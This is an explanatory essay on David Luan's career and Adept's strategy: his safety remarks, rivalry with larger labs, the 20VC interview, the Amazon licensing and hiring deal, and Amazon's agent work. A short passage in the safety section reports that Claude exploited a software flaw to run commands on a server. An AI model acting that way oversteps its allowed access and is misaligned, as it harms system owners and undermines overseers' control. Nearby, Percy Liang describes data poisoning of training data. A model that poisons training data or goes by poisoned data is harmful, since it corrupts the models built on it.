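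Agents now complete a good deal of work without a supervisor. The Remote Labor Index gives them real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A whole project is a much broader instruction than most of the jobs Adept automated, so this is rapid progress up Luan's levels of abstraction. Clients still need someone who can tell good work from bad, because even the best agent fails on most projects. But the best score rose more than 16-fold in about a year, and a supervisor who mainly fixes the agent's failures will have steadily less to do.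 Supervisors may be needed for longer to decide which projects are worth doing and to answer for the results.

### What Luan said about safety

Luan wanted supervision for reliability and training data, and did not present it as a safeguard against dangerous AI. He spoke most directly about safety at the Greylock event in September 2022, where he told Motamedi that "we have a lot, lot more to invest" in it and many questions still to answer. He expected developers to get a standard set of tools for the easier problems, such as inappropriate output. He expected other risks, slightly further off, to be much harder to deal with, but did not say what they were. His most specific worry was that someone could connect a large code model to agents trained by reinforcement learning and use them to break into computer systems. He said many such attacks would become far easier for malicious people.

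One of the 2026 cases resembles this but involved no outside attacker. Anthropic found that Claude had exploited a basic flaw in some software to run commands on a server.

In the same conversation, Liang explained data poisoning, in which an attacker puts harmful material on a web page or in public code and waits for a developer to train a model on it. He called this "a huge gaping hole", because anyone can publish a page and the material is hard to detect, though he added that the threat had not really materialised yet. He also expected people to use large models for fraud, disinformation and spam. He did not think filtering the training data could solve everything, since removing offensive language can also marginalise some groups. He wanted developers to document what each model could do and what people should use it for, and to be open enough for the field to agree on safe practices.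 Luan agreed with him about attackers but did not offer a comparable plan.

The two Adept-era transcripts contain very little else on the subject. Luan does not discuss regulation in either, or go into alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The Latent Space hosts did not ask, although he had managed OpenAI's safety and policy teams. He evidently had views on safety and regulation. He discussed safety and misuse while comparing open and closed AI systems in a June 2024 interview with 20VC, according to One Cerebral's newsletter summary, *How AI agents will revolutionize work and creativity*. A machine-written profile on CEO Interviews also attributes to him an undated warning that lawmakers who do not understand the technology make it easier for people with other motives to shape policy.

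## How did Luan expect Adept to compete with larger labs?

Luan expected a small company to beat larger ones partly because he thought he had seen it happen. He told Latent Space in March 2024 that he woke up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, because Google had enormous computing power and employed the people who had invented the underlying techniques. One of them, Noam Shazeer, had already talked about building a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Luan assumed that Shazeer would get there first.

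After moving to Google, Luan concluded that its credit system for sharing chips had kept anyone from gathering enough of them for one giant model. He thought a research leader should act more like an investor, moving resources to the few ideas that were working and closing down others. If Google had given Shazeer half of its AI chips, he said, "they would have destroyed us".

This account comes from Luan alone, and he was describing a rival he had beaten. He said any Googler could confirm that the credit system existed, and Swyx found it unsurprising, since every lab has to ration its chips somehow. But Luan saw the system from inside only after leaving OpenAI in 2020, the year GPT-3 came out, so he was partly inferring the cause from the result. Google's leaders could also have overruled the system if they had been sure a giant model was worth the cost. Luan said OpenAI was sure, thanks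 largely to its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who kept insisting that data centres would cover the world.

Luan divided modern AI into three phases. In the first, from 2012 to 2017, a few friends could change the field with a paper. In the second, OpenAI won by picking a few large scientific goals and assigning whole teams to them. He expected companies in the third phase to develop the product and the technology together, learning from users, and to beat the second-phase labs as decisively as OpenAI had beaten Google.

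The comparison works only if the big labs were as bad at making products as Google had been at concentrating its chips. That was hard to believe of OpenAI by March 2024, since ChatGPT had passed 100 million weekly users the previous November. Adept probably knew more about how a finance department processes invoices, but OpenAI had far more users to learn from.

### Why not rent a model?

At the Greylock summit in September 2022, Motamedi asked whether founders should build on OpenAI's API, use an open model or train their own. Luan told them to decide first what would make the company stronger over time, such as a deep understanding of one kind of customer or a data flywheel. He worried that start-ups renting a model would do market research for its owner, and that "Amazon basics versions" of their products would then appear. He also told founders to ask how reliable the product had to be,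 because a company that reaches the model through an intermediary has fewer ways to fix mistakes.

Percy Liang was more in favor of renting models, at least at first. He said a founder could test an idea on an API in an afternoon, and might later find that a much smaller model, fine-tuned on the company's own data, was good enough. He thought nobody should start training a 500-billion-parameter model before knowing what it was for.

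Adept knew what its models were for, and at first it had little choice but to train them itself. In February 2025, when he was at Amazon, Luan told Redpoint that Adept had started without a good open model to build on. He compared this to starting an internet business in 2000 and having to ask TSMC, the chip manufacturer, to make your own chip.

By March 2024 developers could pay to use GPT-4 with vision. Raza Habib of the AI company Humanloop asked Luan, through Latent Space, what was still unique to Adept. Luan replied that winning would take an agent stack that was "much more than that of the base model itself". He said anyone who trained on public web data with enough computing power would get a decent general model, and doubling the computing power would make it predictably better. He expected companies that sold only such models to suffer as Meta gave away better versions of Llama and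 the largest firms spent "ridiculous amounts" on training. Adept was "not here to sell you tokens", he said, and he thought it would be safer because it sold agents.

Luan wanted Adept to own every layer of the agent, an approach the industry calls vertical integration. Adept would build a model that was fast and very good at reading office software, but would not try to match the best models on photographs. It would also control the software that clicked and typed, and the product that recorded users' corrections. A company that rented someone else's model could build that software and product too, but could not decide what the model was good at.

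If good general models were about to become cheap and plentiful, Adept could have stopped paying to train its own and spent the money on everything else. Luan answered that customers needed more reliability than a rented model could give them. That may have been true in early 2024, but it would not stay true if general models became reliable enough at office work. Luan said in the same interview that labs learned things from training at the largest scale that they did not publish, and that this knowledge set one lab's models apart from another's. Adept, with about $415 million in total funding, could not train at that scale, so the big labs would have an advantage that it could not buy or copy.

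Luan's best commercial evidence was that Adept had sold out for the first quarter of 2024. That suggests demand, but also that each new customer required a lot of work from Adept's staff, since a company selling finished software seldom has to turn buyers away. Luan said Adept was trying to remove the bottleneck and would say much more about its product and target customers later that year.

### The 20VC interview

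Luan made his fullest argument about the industry in an interview that 20VC released on 24 June 2024, four days before Amazon announced that it was hiring him. There appears to be no public transcript. The show's notes list his main claims, and two automated summaries give his reasoning, though they may leave out some of the conditions he attached to his claims.

According to the notes, the 20VC interviewer asked Luan why he strongly disagreed that foundation models had reached diminishing returns. One automated summary says he distinguished between adding a chip and doubling the number of chips. Suppose a model's score is *S* = *a* + *b* log₂ *C*, where *C* is the amount of computing power used in training. Each doubling of *C* then adds *b* to the score. Starting from one unit, the first doubling takes one more unit, while the tenth takes another 512. Each extra chip therefore adds less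 than the one before, even though progress per doubling is steady. He also expected large gains from self-play in simulated environments, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs.

Few companies can keep competing when steady progress requires spending to keep doubling. Luan expected only five to seven foundation model providers to survive, according to the show's notes. The notes put the cost of the training runs he was discussing at $1 billion to $4 billion, several times the total Adept had raised. He thought the largest cloud companies had to be among the survivors because customers would increasingly buy calls to a model instead of renting servers. According to the other summary, he said independent companies selling models to developers would have to join a big cloud company or build a large business of their own before their product became a commodity.

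He expected chipmakers and model companies to enter each other's markets. If customers deal only with the model, its owner can choose which chips it runs on, so Nvidia would need its own models to avoid becoming a replaceable supplier. Model companies would want their own chips to stop paying Nvidia's profit margin.

Luan again treated Adept as an exception because it sold agents to businesses. But according to both summaries, he also said that only the companies that train models could solve reasoning, and that this would be expensive. Adept needed a model that could reason and had chosen to train its own, so it had many of the same costs as the companies he thought were in trouble. Selling agents gave it a different source of revenue but did little to reduce those costs.

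He was more optimistic about the market for agents, which he thought was 1,000 times larger than the market for robotic process automation (RPA). RPA software repeats a fixed series of clicks, and Luan compared it to a machine following a yellow line painted on a factory floor. An agent reconsiders what to do at each step, so it can handle jobs that vary. RPA suppliers earn a lot from setting up each customer's automations, and he thought agents would ruin their business because employees would teach an agent by showing it the job. Adept had evidently not reached that point in March, when it could not set up new customers fast enough.

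Luan accepted that some software would move from charging per user to charging by the amount of use. He did not think this would work for the most valuable office jobs, where an agent would act as a teammate and help people do things they had not done before. His view is reasonable for research or design, where output is hard to count. It fits Adept's early work less well, since a customer can count processed invoices and may prefer to pay for each one.

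Luan was also cautious about demand. According to the summaries, he thought that most companies were still paying for AI out of experimental budgets, and that established software suppliers might block agents from moving between their programs. Two of Adept's investors, ServiceNow and Workday, were such suppliers.

### The Amazon agreement

Adept was already looking for an exit when the interview appeared. Fortune (2024) covered reports of deal talks with Microsoft on 18 June, and later added that Microsoft said it had no interest in acquiring the company. An aggregator's summary of TechCrunch's *Amazon hires founders away from AI startup Adept* (2024) mentions discussions with Meta and Microsoft, as well as Adept's struggle to bring a product to market.

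The agreement with Amazon became public on 28 June. Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024) reported that Luan and four other co-founders joined the AGI group under Rohit Prasad. Maginative's *Amazon Hires Adept AI Founders, Licenses Their Tech* reproduced Prasad's memo, which names the four as Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot. The memo does not mention Ashish Vaswani or Niki Parmar, the co-founders whom Greylock had introduced alongside Luan in 2022. According to a summary of TechCrunch's story, two co-founders had already left.

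Amazon also licensed Adept's agent technology, its family of multimodal models and "a few datasets", according to a company statement quoted by Verdict. *Amazon Onboards Adept*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the licence was non-exclusive, so Adept could keep using and selling the technology, and that the companies did not disclose the price. The article also discloses that Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, sat on Amazon's board.

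Adept survived as a much smaller company. GeekWire reported that its head of engineering, Zach Brock, became chief executive and that Tim Weingarten stayed on as head of product. Adept had around 100 employees, judging by LinkedIn, and Amazon said about 20 would remain. Other reports said about two-thirds moved to Amazon, which leaves roughly 14 people unaccounted for if all three figures are right.

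In his memo, Prasad praised the team's experience in training multimodal models and building agents. Adept said it made the deal because pursuing both general intelligence and an enterprise product would have meant devoting a lot of its attention to raising money for foundation models. It said it would now concentrate on agents.

In March Luan had said that Adept's focus on agents would protect it from the race to spend more on models. By June, according to the company, paying for models had become the obstacle. This fits the economics he had described to 20VC better than his account of Adept's own position. He had hinted at this difficulty at the end of the Latent Space interview, when he said that AI was becoming an industrial business driven by computing power and that researchers "unfortunately have to embrace it".

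The form of the deal drew regulators' attention. Reuters' *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024) reported on 16 July that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, had informally asked Amazon for more details about the deal. CNBC confirmed the inquiry through its own source. Reuters noted that such requests do not necessarily lead to a formal investigation.

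Fortune (2024) compared the deal to Microsoft's with the start-up Inflection, in which Microsoft had also hired the leaders and licensed the technology without buying the company. A letter to the FTC and the Justice Department, published by Senator Wyden's office, argued that Amazon had "effectively acquired the company" while avoiding the filings a merger requires. The staff figures support the first claim, although Adept kept its name, its technology and some of its people.

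### From Adept to Amazon's agents

By February 2025 Luan was running a new research lab in San Francisco for Amazon. He told Redpoint that people at Amazon understood that a call to a large model or agent might become the basic unit of computing. He had said something similar about cloud companies the previous June. In March 2025 the lab released Nova Act, a model and set of tools for developers to build agents that work in a web browser. Adept had avoided selling to developers, but Amazon already had a cloud business that served them.

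Metacast's *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* (2025), a page for a podcast interview with the journalist Alex Heath, describes Luan as still leading the lab in August 2025. According to the page's summary, he thought progress in language models was slowing and wanted to make agents more reliable through self-play and practice in simulated environments. This approach was the second source of progress he had reportedly described to 20VC.

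By then Amazon was competing with the frontier labs. In October 2024 Anthropic had released a model that could operate a computer, and in January 2025 OpenAI had followed with an agent called Operator. Luan told Redpoint that Operator was "super impressive" and seemed better than Anthropic's product, though he thought both were still too unreliable.

### Was it the strategy or the money?

Later results count against the part of Luan's plan that relied on a specialised model. General models from Anthropic and OpenAI now operate computers far better than anything Adept showed, and the same models write code and do research. Adept's head start of more than two years on Anthropic's first computer-using model did not give it a lasting lead.

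Luan had moved away from some of the plan by February 2025. He told Redpoint that he used to expect a technical lead in one area to bring a lead in the next, but had seen "so little compounding". He still expected companies to use specialised models, but "not for technical reasons". His example was a bank that has to stop two divisions from sharing information, even through a model trained on data from both. In 2024 he had given a technical reason, that by specialising Adept could put its limited capacity into the skills an agent needed.

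In Luan's defence, the larger companies took the direction he had recommended. They trained models to take actions as well as write text, built products around them and used reinforcement learning to improve them. Amazon valued Adept's work enough to license it and hire most of the staff. On this view, Adept was right about agents and simply ran out of money to train the models that agents needed.

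The defence is persuasive about agents but less so about the company, because Adept needed so much money as a result of its own strategy. It had raised enough to build a product on someone else's model for years, but it chose to train its own. That was sensible in 2022, when it could not rent a suitable model, but much harder to justify once it could. Luan had also argued that very few companies would be able to keep up with the cost of training.

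Renting another lab's models might not have saved Adept either. Seven months after Luan left, OpenAI was selling its own computer-using agent, so a start-up that relied on OpenAI's models would have been competing with its supplier. Luan had warned founders about this risk in 2022. When Redpoint asked whether a company like Adept could succeed if it started in 2025, he said he had "a huge amount of uncertainty". He was more confident that start-ups could help people use the models' capabilities. He said many labs would have similar models, so knowing the customer would matter more than controlling the model.
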